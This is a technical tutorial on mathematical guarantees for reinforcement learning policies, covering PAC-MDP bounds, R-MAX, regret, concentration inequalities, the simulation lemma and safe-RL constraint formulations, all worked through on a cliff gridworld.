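# Guarantees for learned policies, from PAC-MDP bounds to heuristic safety

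## What a guarantee about a learned policy says

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. The agent learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A guarantee about a learned policy is a mathematical statement that, under certain assumptions, limits how badly the policy can behave. Some guarantees limit how often the agent acts much worse than the best possible policy would. Others limit the probability that a new policy does worse than the one already in use, or rule out particular events altogether. Many methods called "safe reinforcement learning" are supported only by measurements, because no theorem covers them as people actually run them.

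### A grid with a cliff

The usual model of the problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and, for each state-action pair, a probability distribution over next states and a distribution over rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

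Take as a running example a grid of 25 cells, each of them a state:

```
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .
.  ~  ~  ~  .
S  C  C  C  G
```

The agent starts at S. Its four actions move it one cell up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the goal G and 0 in all other cells. The three cells marked C are a cliff. An agent that enters the goal or the cliff stays there. The cells marked ~ are slippery, and any move the agent begins there sends it into the cliff with probability 0.02.

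The value of a policy π in a state s is the expected discounted sum of the rewards to come,

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big].$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. No reward exceeds 1, so no value exceeds 1/(1−γ) = 10. The goal has value 10 and the cliff has value 0.

The edge policy goes up once, right four times along the slippery cells, and then down. It takes six moves, three of them risky, and its value from the start is 0.98³ × 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.00. The cautious policy climbs one row higher before turning right. It takes eight moves, none of them risky, and its value is 10 × 0.9⁸ = 4.30.

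The advantage of an action is the value of taking it once and then following the policy, minus the value of following the policy immediately. An agent that moves left at the start bumps into the wall and wastes one step. If it then follows the cautious policy, it gets 0.9 × 4.30 = 3.87, so moving left has advantage 3.87 − 4.30 = −0.43 under that policy. Moving right from the start leads into the cliff and has advantage −4.30.

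Stationarity has two meanings. A stationary policy chooses its action from the current state alone, whereas a learning algorithm is a non-stationary policy because its choices depend on everything it has seen. A stationary environment is one whose transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and almost every guarantee computed from past data assumes this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) gives two examples where the assumption fails, a robot that has worn since the data were collected and bacteria that have become resistant to a treatment. On the grid, suppose the chance of slipping rises from 0.02 to 0.1 after the data are collected. The edge policy's value drops to 3.87, so a certificate that correctly placed it above 4.5 when issued is now false.

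### High return and no falls

An agent that maximises expected return takes the edge, because its value of 5.00 is higher than any other route's, even though the agent falls off the cliff in 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% of attempts. The detour adds two moves, which multiply the value by 0.81, so the agent will take the edge whenever the chance of falling is below 19%. A designer could lower this threshold by adding a penalty for falling, but with any finite penalty the agent would still take the edge if the chance of slipping were small enough.

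A requirement that the agent never fall is a constraint, which the cautious policy meets and the optimal one does not. Constraints come in several forms that are easy to confuse, and Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The most popular one limits the expected total safety cost over an episode. A chance constraint limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Stricter versions require a cost limit to hold with probability 1, either over the whole episode or at every step.

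The probability of ever being unsafe is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, because every unsafe episode contains at least one such step. The two values can be far apart. In a ten-step episode on the grid, the edge policy falls with probability 0.059, but its expected number of steps in the cliff is 0.35, since an agent that falls early stays there for the rest of the episode. A limit of 0.05 on expected unsafe steps therefore keeps the chance of falling at or below 5%, but it also rejects some policies that would have satisfied the chance constraint. With a slip probability of 0.015, for instance, the edge policy falls in only 4.4% of episodes but spends an average of 0.27 steps in the cliff. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) make the same point in general terms in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*: a well-chosen cost can imply a chance constraint, but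 the two formulations are not equivalent.

A limit on an expectation also guarantees little about a single episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example of a tiny MDP in which each move left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and a move right stops both. If expected damage is limited to 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 every time. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 units of damage, but the first does more than 10 units of damage in about 13% of episodes, a probability of (5/6)¹¹.

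### Five questions to put to a guarantee

A complete guarantee specifies the quantity it bounds, what that quantity is compared with, whether the guarantee covers the learning period or only the finished policy, the probability with which it holds, and the assumptions it requires.

A guarantee can also bound a number of time steps, as PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct") guarantees do for algorithms such as R-MAX. Strehl and colleagues count every step on which the learner's current policy has a value more than ε below the optimum from its current state, and require this count to stay below a polynomial in the size of the problem with probability at least 1−δ. They point out that the definition limits neither when the bad steps occur nor how bad they are. The definition has some odd consequences on the grid with ε = 1. The cautious policy counts as near-optimal, as does the edge policy,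 because it is only 0.70 below the optimum at the start. An agent lying at the bottom of the cliff makes no further mistakes by this count, because the optimal value there is 0 and every policy attains it.

A guarantee commonly compares the learned policy with the optimal policy, a baseline (the policy already in use) or a specification (a formal statement of permitted behaviour). Thomas calls a method safe if, with high confidence, every change it makes to the policy is an improvement. Replacing the cautious policy with the edge policy is safe by that standard, but it violates the specification "never enter a cliff cell". The choice of comparison also affects how many time steps a guarantee requires. According to Thomas, a PAC algorithm from 2012 needed roughly 10¹⁷ time steps to guarantee near-optimality on a gridworld similar to his own 4-by-4 one. On his gridworld, his methods could guarantee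 an improvement after about 10³ time steps, but that guarantee doesn't establish how far the improved policy is from the optimal one.

Whether a guarantee covers training matters because an agent learns by trying actions. Suppose an agent has already found the cautious policy but still takes a random action on one step in ten. It has a 0.1 × 1/4 = 2.5% chance of walking into the cliff on its first move, although it would never fall if it always followed the policy it has learned. Mestres and colleagues observe that the standard algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout training. Some applications cannot tolerate violations during training, and Wachi and colleagues name planetary exploration and medical treatment as areas where researchers have required safety at every step from the start. A shield, which blocks or replaces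 unsafe actions, is one way to meet this requirement.

The guarantee "with 95% confidence, the policy falls in at most 6% of episodes" contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The 6% limits how often the policy falls, while the 95% reflects the possibility that the data used to infer that limit were unlucky. In this report, δ always refers to the probability concerning the data.

The probability of failure also accumulates over updates. Mestres and colleagues prove that over K policy updates their method keeps the constraint violation below a certain margin with probability at least 1−Kδ′, where δ′ is the failure probability of one update. Keeping the total at 0.05 over 50 updates therefore requires a δ′ of 0.001. The number of episodes each update needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ′, and lowering δ′ from 0.05 to 0.001 less than doubles that number.

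Most guarantees fail in practice because their assumptions don't hold. People often model real problems as MDPs when they are not, and as Thomas remarks, an analysis that starts from the MDP does not account for the resulting error. He therefore proves his results for a more general model in which the agent sees only an observation of the state. Guarantees may also assume that the reward measures what the designer cares about. Thomas recalls Norbert Wiener's 1964 warning that a goal-seeking machine does what we ask for, which may differ from what we should have asked for. If a designer cares about falls but rewards only reaching the goal, the result will be the edge policy, and every guarantee about return will still hold. The algorithm that runs on the machine may also differ from the one in the theorem. Mestres and colleagues ran their policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone, and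 they say that the implementation did not meet some of the theorem's assumptions, so the evidence of safety for those robots comes from the experiments.

### Three inequalities

Hoeffding's inequality turns a sample average into a bound on an expected value. Run a policy for n independent episodes whose returns all lie in an interval of width b. The probability that the average return exceeds the true expected return by m or more is at most $e^{-2nm^2/b^2}$. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

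$$m=b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For returns between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires n = ln(20)/0.02, or 150 episodes. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, state the two-sided form, which has 2/δ in place of 1/δ and requires 185 episodes. The one-sided form is enough for a lower bound on performance. Halving the margin to 0.05 increases the one-sided requirement from 150 episodes to 600.

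We can apply this to the grid by cutting each run off after ten steps and dividing the discounted return by 6.51, the largest possible sum of ten discounted rewards. The edge policy then has an expected return of 0.26 and the cautious policy 0.13. If 150 episodes of the edge policy average 0.26, we can say with 95% confidence that its true expected return is at least 0.16, which is higher than the cautious policy's 0.13. The agent will have gone over the cliff in about nine of those 150 episodes.

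The episodes must be independent of the choice of policy, because someone who uses the same data to select and test a policy will tend to pick one that did well by chance. The width b must also be small, since the required number of episodes grows with b². When the data come from a different policy, analysts reweight the episodes by importance weights, which are ratios of action probabilities under the two policies. These weights can make b very large. Jiang and Li note that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, and that people therefore use normal approximations, which do not give an exact guarantee.

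The simulation lemma concerns errors in a model of the environment. Take two MDPs with the same states and actions, and let one policy run in both. Suppose their expected rewards differ by at most $e_R$, and their next-state distributions by at most $e_P$ in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities. Let D be the largest difference between the policy's values in the two MDPs. On any one step, the rewards contribute at most $e_R$ to it. The two distributions place at most $e_P/2$ of their probability on different states, and each unit of misplaced probability costs at most 1/(1−γ). The values from the next state onwards already differ by up to D, discounted once. Hence

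$$D\le e_R+\frac{\gamma e_P}{2(1-\gamma)}+\gamma D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D\le \frac{e_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma e_P}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With exact rewards, γ = 0.9 and $e_P$ = 0.02, the bound is 0.9 on a scale of 10. An error of one percentage point in the next-state distribution can therefore shift the value by almost a tenth of its range. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) restates the lemma for rewards with any maximum, which multiplies the transition term by that maximum.

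Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the bound is somewhat loose and explain why. The recursion charges for a fresh $e_P/2$ of misplaced probability at every step, and after enough steps this comes to more probability than there is. They track the overlap between the two state distributions instead, which after t steps is still at least $(1-e_P/2)^t$, and arrive at

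$$D\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-e_R}{1-\gamma(1-e_P/2)}.$$

For the same numbers, this is 0.83. A two-state example proves that no better bound is possible, and it fits inside the grid. An agent at the goal actually stays there, with value 10. Suppose a faulty model gives it a 0.01 probability of sliding into the cliff at each step. The L1 error is then 0.02, and the value under the model is 9.17. The two bounds nearly agree for small errors, but at $e_P$ = 0.22 the original lemma allows a difference of 9.9, which is almost uninformative, while the tight bound allows about 5.

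The lemma bounds how much one policy's value can differ between two environments. A policy that is optimal in a faulty model can fall short of the real environment's best policy by twice that bound, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the chosen one. At an L1 error of 0.02, the loss can therefore reach 1.65 by the tight bound. That exceeds a tolerance of ε = 1, so the model is not accurate enough to ensure a near-optimal policy on the grid. By the original lemma, an error of about 0.011 would be small enough.

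Pinsker's inequality links two measures of how far apart two distributions are. Total variation is half the L1 distance, or equivalently the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The KL divergence of p from q is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all outcomes, in units called nats. Pinsker's inequality is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

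If a method limits the KL divergence between the old and the new policy in a state to κ = 0.01, the total variation between their action probabilities is at most 0.071. For example, changing the probabilities of two actions from 50% each to 57% and 43% gives a divergence of 0.0098, just under the limit.

Because of the square root in Pinsker's inequality, certifying a small distance requires a much smaller divergence. Using the inequality to guarantee an L1 error of at most 0.02 in a transition model requires a divergence of no more than 0.0002 nats. The inequality also works in one direction only, so a small total variation doesn't guarantee a small divergence. Suppose the old policy never steps right at the start of the grid and the new one does so 1% of the time. Their total variation is 0.01, but the divergence of the new policy from the old is infinite because the new policy takes an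 action to which the old one gave zero probability. The divergence of the old policy from the new is about 0.01, so it matters which of the two divergences a method limits.

### Five kinds of assurance

PAC-MDP theory bounds the number of steps on which a learner is far from optimal. High-confidence evaluation gives a lower bound on the value of one policy, usually for comparison with a baseline. A KL trust region keeps each updated policy close to the current one and, where a theorem applies, limits how much the update can reduce the return. Verification and synthesis establish that a policy satisfies a specification in a given model of the environment. Heuristic methods are designed to make behaviour safer and are evaluated by measuring it, but no theorem applies to the method as run.

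These guarantees bound different things, so they don't form a single scale from strong to weak. For example, the edge policy is optimal, and 150 episodes are enough to certify that it beats the cautious policy, but it breaks a rule against falling about once in every seventeen attempts.

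## PAC-MDP guarantees of near-optimal behaviour

Sham Kakade introduced the count of bad steps behind PAC-MDP guarantees in his doctoral thesis of 2003, as the sample complexity of exploration. Write $\mathcal{A}_t$ for the learning algorithm at step t, with everything it has seen so far, and $s_t$ for the agent's current state. The count includes every step on which

$$V^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t) < V^*(s_t)-\varepsilon,$$

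where V* is the value of the optimal policy. The polynomial that limits the count may depend on the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ), and the limit must hold with probability at least 1−δ for every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1. Strehl and colleagues call a PAC-MDP algorithm efficient if its memory and its computation per step are polynomial too.

The left-hand side is the value of running the learner from this step onwards, including all its future experiments. An agent that will lose a lot of reward on an experiment five steps later can therefore be making a mistake now, even if its current action is right.

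### Regret, identification and uniform-PAC

Most theoretical work measures regret instead, which is the total return the learner has lost over its first T episodes compared with the optimal policy. An agent can do well on one criterion and badly on the other. On the grid, an agent that always follows the cautious policy loses 0.70 per episode. With ε = 1 it makes no mistakes, but its regret after 1,000 episodes is 700. Another agent takes the edge path except in episodes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it jumps off the cliff. After a million episodes it has jumped 20 times and its regret is about 100, but it will keep jumping, so its number of mistakes grows without limit.

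No algorithm can do well on both PAC and expected regret. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, prove this with two slot machines. Suppose one pays out 55% of the time and the other 50%. A PAC learner with a small enough ε must, with high probability, eventually stop playing the worse machine. But if that machine actually paid out 60% of the time, an unlucky start could still make it look like a 50% machine. The learner would then abandon it for good and lose an average of 0.05 on every later play, so its expected regret would grow in proportion to the number of plays.

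In best-policy identification, the learner stops after some number of episodes τ and returns one policy, which must be within ε of optimal with probability at least 1−δ. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) compares this definition with the other two. A learner that identifies a good policy and then follows it forever has at most τ bad episodes, so identification with a polynomial τ gives a PAC-MDP guarantee. The converse doesn't hold, because a PAC-MDP learner need not be able to detect when it has made its last mistake.

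Dann and colleagues also propose a stronger criterion, uniform-PAC. With probability at least 1−δ, the number of episodes with a loss above ε must stay below a polynomial in 1/ε for every ε simultaneously. An ordinary PAC algorithm receives ε in advance and may stop learning once its loss falls to ε, so it can remain ε/2 below the optimum forever. A uniform-PAC algorithm converges to optimal behaviour with high probability.

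It also has low regret. Regret is the sum of the losses over episodes, which equals the integral over ε of the number of episodes whose loss exceeds ε. If that number is at most C/ε², and of course at most T, then

$$\text{regret}\le\int_0^\infty \min(T,\,C/\varepsilon^2)\,d\varepsilon = 2\sqrt{CT}.$$

An ordinary PAC bound covers only one ε. Even with the best ε for a known T, it yields regret of order T^(2/3). For a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000. The uniform-PAC regret bound does not contradict the slot-machine result, because it holds with probability 1−δ and allows linear regret otherwise.

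To satisfy the uniform-PAC criterion, an algorithm must keep using new data forever without its confidence intervals ever failing. Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV, does this with intervals that shrink like √(ln ln n / n) after n observations. Earlier algorithms used √(ln T / n), where T counts all episodes. Because ln T keeps growing, the interval around any neglected action eventually becomes wide enough that the agent tries the action again, so it never stops making mistakes. Dann and colleagues define uniform-PAC only for episodic problems and leave the discounted, never-ending setting as an open problem.

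### R-MAX step by step

E3 ("explicit explore or exploit"), by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, was the first algorithm with a polynomial guarantee that did not depend on resets. Langford's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning on MDPs*, describe how it works. A state becomes known when the agent has tried every action there often enough. E3 then solves two planning problems on the known states, one with the real rewards and one that gives a reward of 1 for leaving the known region. If the best plan for leaving has more than a small chance of success, the agent explores. Otherwise, it exploits what it knows.

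R-MAX, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, needs only one planning problem because it assumes the best about everything unknown. In the version that Strehl and colleagues analyse, with no prior information about values, it works as follows:

1. Set every action value Q(s,a) to 1/(1−γ), the highest value possible, and every visit count n(s,a) to 0.
2. In the current state, take the action with the highest Q.
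3. If that state-action pair has fewer than m visits, record the reward and the next state, and add 1 to its count.
4. When a count reaches m, treat the pair as known. Estimate its mean reward R̂ and its next-state probabilities T̂ from the m visits, and replan by solving, for all known pairs,

$$Q(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat T(s'|s,a)\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

5. Leave Q at its initial value for unknown pairs, and return to step 2.

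R-MAX ignores any visits to a pair after the m-th.

Suppose R-MAX runs on the grid and the agent is returned to the start after each attempt. All 100 state-action pairs begin with value 10. Once the four actions at the start are known, going up has value 0.9 × 10 = 9, because everything in the next cell is still unknown. Going right, into the cliff, also has value 9 until the agent has learned that the bottom of the cliff gives no reward. The optimism shrinks with distance, so an unknown pair seven moves away is worth at most 10 × 0.9⁷ = 4.78 to an agent at the start. Once the edge route is known, with its value of 5.00, the agent takes it and doesn't head for the far corner, so R-MAX doesn't need to learn the whole environment.

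### Why the mistakes run out

Strehl and colleagues show that any algorithm that always takes the action with the highest Q value is PAC-MDP if it meets three conditions with high probability. The proof uses an imaginary MDP, $M_K$, which behaves exactly like the real one on known state-action pairs. An unknown pair in $M_K$ leads to a state where the agent collects that pair's current Q value. Let $V_t(s)$ be the highest action value in state $s$ at step $t$, and let $\pi_t$ be the policy that takes the highest-valued action in each state.

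*Optimism* requires $V_t(s)\ge V^*(s)-\varepsilon$. R-MAX meets this condition because it gives unknown state-action pairs the highest possible value, which can only raise the value of a state, and errors in the estimated model lower that value only slightly.

*Accuracy* requires $V_t(s)-V^{\pi_t}_{M_K}(s)\le\varepsilon$, which means that the agent overestimates the value of its policy in $M_K$ by at most $\varepsilon$. R-MAX satisfies this condition when $m$ is large enough for the simulation lemma to apply to the known pairs.

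*Bounded learning* requires that the number of changes to Q plus the number of escapes from the known region never exceed some ζ. In R-MAX, an escape is a visit to an unknown state-action pair. Each pair becomes known after m visits, so there are at most SAm escapes, and R-MAX changes Q only when a pair reaches its mth visit.

Now look ahead L = ln(1/(ε(1−γ)))/(1−γ) steps, far enough that later rewards hardly matter. Let p be the probability that the agent escapes or changes a value within those steps. If it does neither, it behaves exactly as $\pi_t$ would in $M_K$. If it does, it loses at most 2V_max, where V_max is the largest possible value. So

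$$V^{\mathcal{A}_t}(s_t)\;\ge\;V^{\pi_t}_{M_K}(s_t)-\varepsilon-2V_{\max}\,p\;\ge\;V_t(s_t)-2\varepsilon-2V_{\max}\,p\;\ge\;V^*(s_t)-3\varepsilon-2V_{\max}\,p.$$

If p is below ε/(2V_max), the agent is within 4ε of optimal. If p is higher, the agent may be making a mistake, but it has a fair chance of learning something in the next L steps. It can learn something at most ζ times, so the number of mistakes is roughly ζ × L × 2V_max/ε.

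We can put numbers into this argument for the grid. A final tolerance of 1 means running it with ε = 0.25, so L is 37 steps and p must be at least 1 in 80 whenever the agent makes a mistake. Each escape then accounts for about 80 × 37, or 3,000, bad steps. By the simulation lemma in its original form, a value error of 0.25 requires next-state probabilities with an L1 error of at most 0.0056. Strehl and colleagues use a concentration inequality under which, with probability 1−δ′, this error is at most

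$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,[\ln(2^S-2)+\ln(1/\delta')]}{m}}.$$

The grid is simple enough for a person to solve at a glance, but with 25 states and 100 state-action pairs, m is about 1.7 million visits per pair. The bound therefore allows 170 million escapes and about 500 billion steps on which the policy is not near-optimal.

### Delayed Q-learning

The term ln(2^S) in the last formula grows in proportion to S. It appears because R-MAX estimates a whole distribution over next states for every state-action pair. Delayed Q-learning stores one number per pair instead of a model, so on the grid it stores 100 numbers, while a full transition model has 2,500. After m visits to a pair, it averages the m observed values of r + γV(s′) and adds a small bonus ε₁. The result replaces the old Q value only if it is lower by at least ε₁. Averaging single numbers requires no factor of S, and the bonus keeps the values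 optimistic.

The proof uses the same three conditions, but a pair now counts as known when its Q value is nearly consistent with the values of the states it leads to. Each Q value starts at no more than 1/(1−γ), never drops below 0, and falls by at least ε₁ at each change, so it can change at most 1/((1−γ)ε₁) times. Strehl and colleagues set ε₁ = ε(1−γ)/3. For the grid with ε = 0.25, that allows 1,200 changes per pair, and each change needs m fresh visits because the algorithm discards earlier ones. The bound therefore has extra factors of 1/ε and 1/(1−γ)² in exchange for one fewer factor of S.

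### The number of steps on the grid

Strehl and colleagues give these bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms:

$$\text{R-MAX: }\;\frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6}\qquad\qquad\text{Delayed Q-learning: }\;\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8}$$

With S = 25, A = 4, ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the two bounds come to 2.5 billion and 10 billion steps. At one step per second, the smaller number would take 79 years. With the same ε and γ, Delayed Q-learning has the smaller bound only when there are more than 100 states. Strehl and colleagues also prove that, for some MDPs, any algorithm of a broad class must make at least on the order of (SA/ε²) ln(S/δ) mistakes, which is about 600 for this grid. In 2009, the known upper and lower bounds for a problem of this size therefore differed by a factor of about four million.

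Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, narrowed the gap from both sides. Their upper bound is of order

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3}\ln\frac1\delta,$$

or 300,000 steps on the grid, which is three and a half days at one step per second.

Part of the saving comes from a better concentration inequality. In a state that pays 1 per step and where the agent stays with probability p, an error in the estimate of p changes the state's value by about 1/(1−γ)² times as much, but only when p is close to 1 and the outcome therefore hardly varies. Hoeffding's inequality does not account for this low variance. It gives the same bound as for a fair coin, which leads to about 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) visits. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance p(1−p), which is below 1−γ when p exceeds γ, so it removes one factor of 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, that reduces the number of visits by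 a factor of ten.

The upper bound assumes that each action leads to at most two possible next states and that the algorithm knows which two. The grid meets the first assumption because every move ends either in one particular cell or in the cliff. Knowing those states in advance would tell the learner quite a lot about where the cliff is. Without these assumptions, Lattimore and Hutter's bound grows by a factor of about S, though they believed a better proof could avoid this.

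Their lower bound needs no such restriction, holds for every algorithm, and matches the upper bound up to logarithms. The construction is based on an MDP with four states. The agent waits in one state for about 1/(1−γ) steps and then moves to a decision state, where one action is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a good state rather than a bad one. Finding that action takes about A/(ε²(1−γ)²) attempts. The agent has no choice to make while it waits, but if it is going to choose wrongly later, its value is already too low, so every waiting step counts as a mistake. This adds the last factor of 1/(1−γ). The construction only works for small ε because it adds 16ε(1−γ) to a probability of one half. With γ = 0.9, ε can't exceed about 0.3, so the lower bound doesn't apply to the grid at ε = 1.

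The upper bounds from 2009 to 2012 range from 300,000 to 10 billion on the same grid. Most of the difference comes from how tightly each algorithm was analysed. So these figures are poor predictions of how long learning will take, and a smaller one isn't strong evidence that an algorithm will learn faster in practice. Even the order of magnitude depends on which factors we leave out. The logarithms in Lattimore and Hutter's theorem multiply to about 2,200 on the grid, which turns the basic 100,000 steps into 220 million before any constants. The formulas do reliably describe growth. Under the 2012 bound, doubling the number of states doubles the number of mistakes, and halving 1−γ multiplies it by eight.

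### Minimax results since then

A rate is minimax when some algorithm achieves it and no algorithm can improve on it in the worst case. For episodes of H steps, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove a lower bound of order (SAH³/ε²) ln(1/δ) episodes, both for identifying a good policy and for PAC-MDP learning. This bound applies when the transition probabilities may change from one step of the episode to the next. If they stay the same, as on the grid, the bound for identifying a policy has H² in place of H³.

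Algorithms had trouble reaching this rate except at very small ε. UBEV's guarantee, for example, is close to the lower bound only when ε is below 1/(S²A), or 0.0004 on the grid. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues removed this kind of condition and reached SAH³/ε², up to logarithmic factors, for every ε. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026), a survey of work from 2018 to 2025, treats this as the settled rate for finite problems. With H = 10 and ε = 1, it comes to 100,000 ten-step episodes for a problem of the grid's size. If the agent must explore before the reward is chosen and then handle any possible reward, the best rate listed in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* has another factor of S, which makes 2.5 million episodes.

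The most precise results assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample for any state-action pair, so the learner does not need to explore. The rate is SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples. *Minimax PAC Bounds for Learning in Exogenous Contextual MDPs* (2026) cites a proof that standard Q-learning needs more samples, with (1−γ)⁴ in place of (1−γ)³, a tenfold difference at γ = 0.9. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) settles the rate up to a constant factor and describes the setting as highly idealized. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) reaches the corresponding rate for long-run average reward, also with a simulator. Unlike earlier methods, its method does not require advance knowledge of the span, which measures how much the starting state matters in the long run.

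### The combination lock

All of these algorithms deliberately explore states and actions they have little data on. Many practical methods explore by adding random actions instead, and a combination lock is the standard example of how badly that can perform. Langford's version is a chain of states. In each state, one action leads to the next state and all the others lead back to the beginning. The only rewarded action is in the last state. Let's say this action gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is, so that it can collect the reward on every later step.

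Until the agent has seen a reward, it has nothing to guide it. If it chooses actions at random, it must get every one right in a row to reach the reward. With four actions and ten states, this takes an average of (4¹⁰ − 1)/0.75 steps, or 1.4 million. With 25 states, it takes 1.5 × 10¹⁵. An agent that remembers which actions it has tried, and walks to the nearest untried one, needs far fewer. The ten-state lock has 40 state-action pairs, and trying each takes at most 10 steps, for a total of at most 400. The 25-state lock has 100 pairs, and trying each takes at most 25 steps, for a total of at most 2,500. One try per pair is enough here because the transitions are deterministic.

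So random exploration takes time exponential in the length of the lock, and no algorithm that explores only in this way can be PAC-MDP. R-MAX avoids the problem because its optimistic values draw the agent towards states it has not yet explored well. However, a discounted guarantee doesn't require an agent to open every lock. With γ = 0.9, the reward at the end of the 25-state lock has a discounted value of only 10 × 0.9²⁴ = 0.80 at the start, so an agent with a tolerance of 1 can stay there forever without making a mistake.

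Langford proves that even a good explorer needs on the order of TSA actions, where T is the length of time that matters. He concludes that very large problems would be unsolvable under these assumptions. Since people solve such problems every day, he argues that theorists need more assumptions or different ones.

### What happens when a premise fails

R-MAX counts visits to states, so the agent must be able to recognise a state when it returns to it. Suppose the agent on the grid can observe only its column. The middle column contains a cliff cell, a slippery cell and three safe ones. The agent will treat all five cells as one state, and the results of a move from that state will depend on how the agent got there. The recorded frequencies then don't estimate any fixed transition probability, and the accuracy condition fails.

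Observing too much is also a problem. A black-and-white camera image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values. Li (2025) notes in the doctoral thesis *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that in very large state spaces an agent may well never see the same state twice. If so, no visit count reaches m, and R-MAX treats everything as unknown for as long as it runs. The theorem still holds, but its bound is far too large to be useful.

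Stationarity matters because R-MAX never revises its estimates for a known pair. If the chance of slipping rises to 0.3 after the agent has learned the edge route, the route's value drops from 5.00 to 1.82 while the cautious policy stays at 4.30. The agent keeps taking the edge and makes a mistake every time it starts, so the number of mistakes has no bound. UBEV would eventually adjust because it uses all its data, but the old observations would outweigh the new ones for a long time, and its theorem wouldn't cover the delay. Some papers, including the one by Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, use "non-stationary" for transitions that differ between steps of an episode but are the same in every episode, so their results don't apply to an environment that changes between episodes.

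Bounded rewards justify the optimism. Suppose the designer believes that no reward exceeds 1, but the top right corner of the grid pays 3 per step. Going there and staying is worth 30 × 0.9⁸ = 12.9 from the start. R-MAX values the unknown corner at no more than 10 × 0.9⁸ = 4.30, so an agent that already knows the edge route may never explore it. If the bound is known but isn't 1, the designer can rescale the rewards, though ε shrinks along with them. Dann and colleagues point out that their proof could also allow unbounded noise in the rewards if the noise has a known scale and is subgaussian, meaning that large deviations are at least as rare as under some normal distribution.

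### Large state spaces and the agnostic lower bound

One response to an enormous state space is to require only that the learner find a policy within ε of the best one in a given class Π, such as the policies that one neural network can represent. Theorists call this setting agnostic because the class need not contain an optimal policy. The same approach works very well in supervised learning, since the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of classifiers.

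It doesn't work in reinforcement learning without further assumptions. Li states a result from 2016 that, for some policy classes, any learner needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\;|\Pi|,\;|\mathcal{X}|A\}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, where |Π| is the number of policies, |𝒳| is the number of states, and each episode's return lies between 0 and 1. A generative model doesn't help.

Each term matches the number of episodes a simple strategy needs, so the bound is nearly tight. The learner can try every policy about 1/ε² times, which takes |Π|/ε² episodes. It can ignore the policy class and learn the environment state by state, which takes |𝒳|A/ε² episodes. Or it can act at random and score each policy on the episodes where the random actions match that policy's choices. A given deterministic policy matches one episode in A^H, so this takes about A^H/ε² episodes.

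In supervised learning, a labelled picture of a cat can be used to evaluate every classifier, whereas an episode can be used to evaluate only the policies that would have taken the same actions. If the episode is long, there may be almost no such policies.

On the grid with ten-step episodes, A^H is about a million and there are 4²⁵, or about 10¹⁵, deterministic policies, but |𝒳|A is only 100, so state-by-state learning is clearly the best of the three. For an agent with the camera, four actions and 100-step episodes, the smallest term is likely to be 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

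A practical guarantee for large problems therefore needs an assumption about the structure of the environment. In a factored MDP, the state consists of several variables, and each variable's next value depends on only a few of the others. Twenty on-off variables make about a million states, and a full transition model with four actions has about 4 × 10¹² entries. If each variable depends on three others, 640 probabilities specify the transition model. Strehl and colleagues note that such structure can reduce the sample complexity exponentially. But the learner must know, or be able to find out, which variables depend on which.

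In a linear MDP, the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. Steier gives a bound of d³H⁴/ε² episodes for this case, which does not depend on the number of states. For d = 10 and H = 10, that is 10 million episodes at ε = 1, so on the grid it would be a hundred times larger than the bound for finite problems. For the same d and H, it is the smaller bound when there are more than 10,000 state-action pairs.

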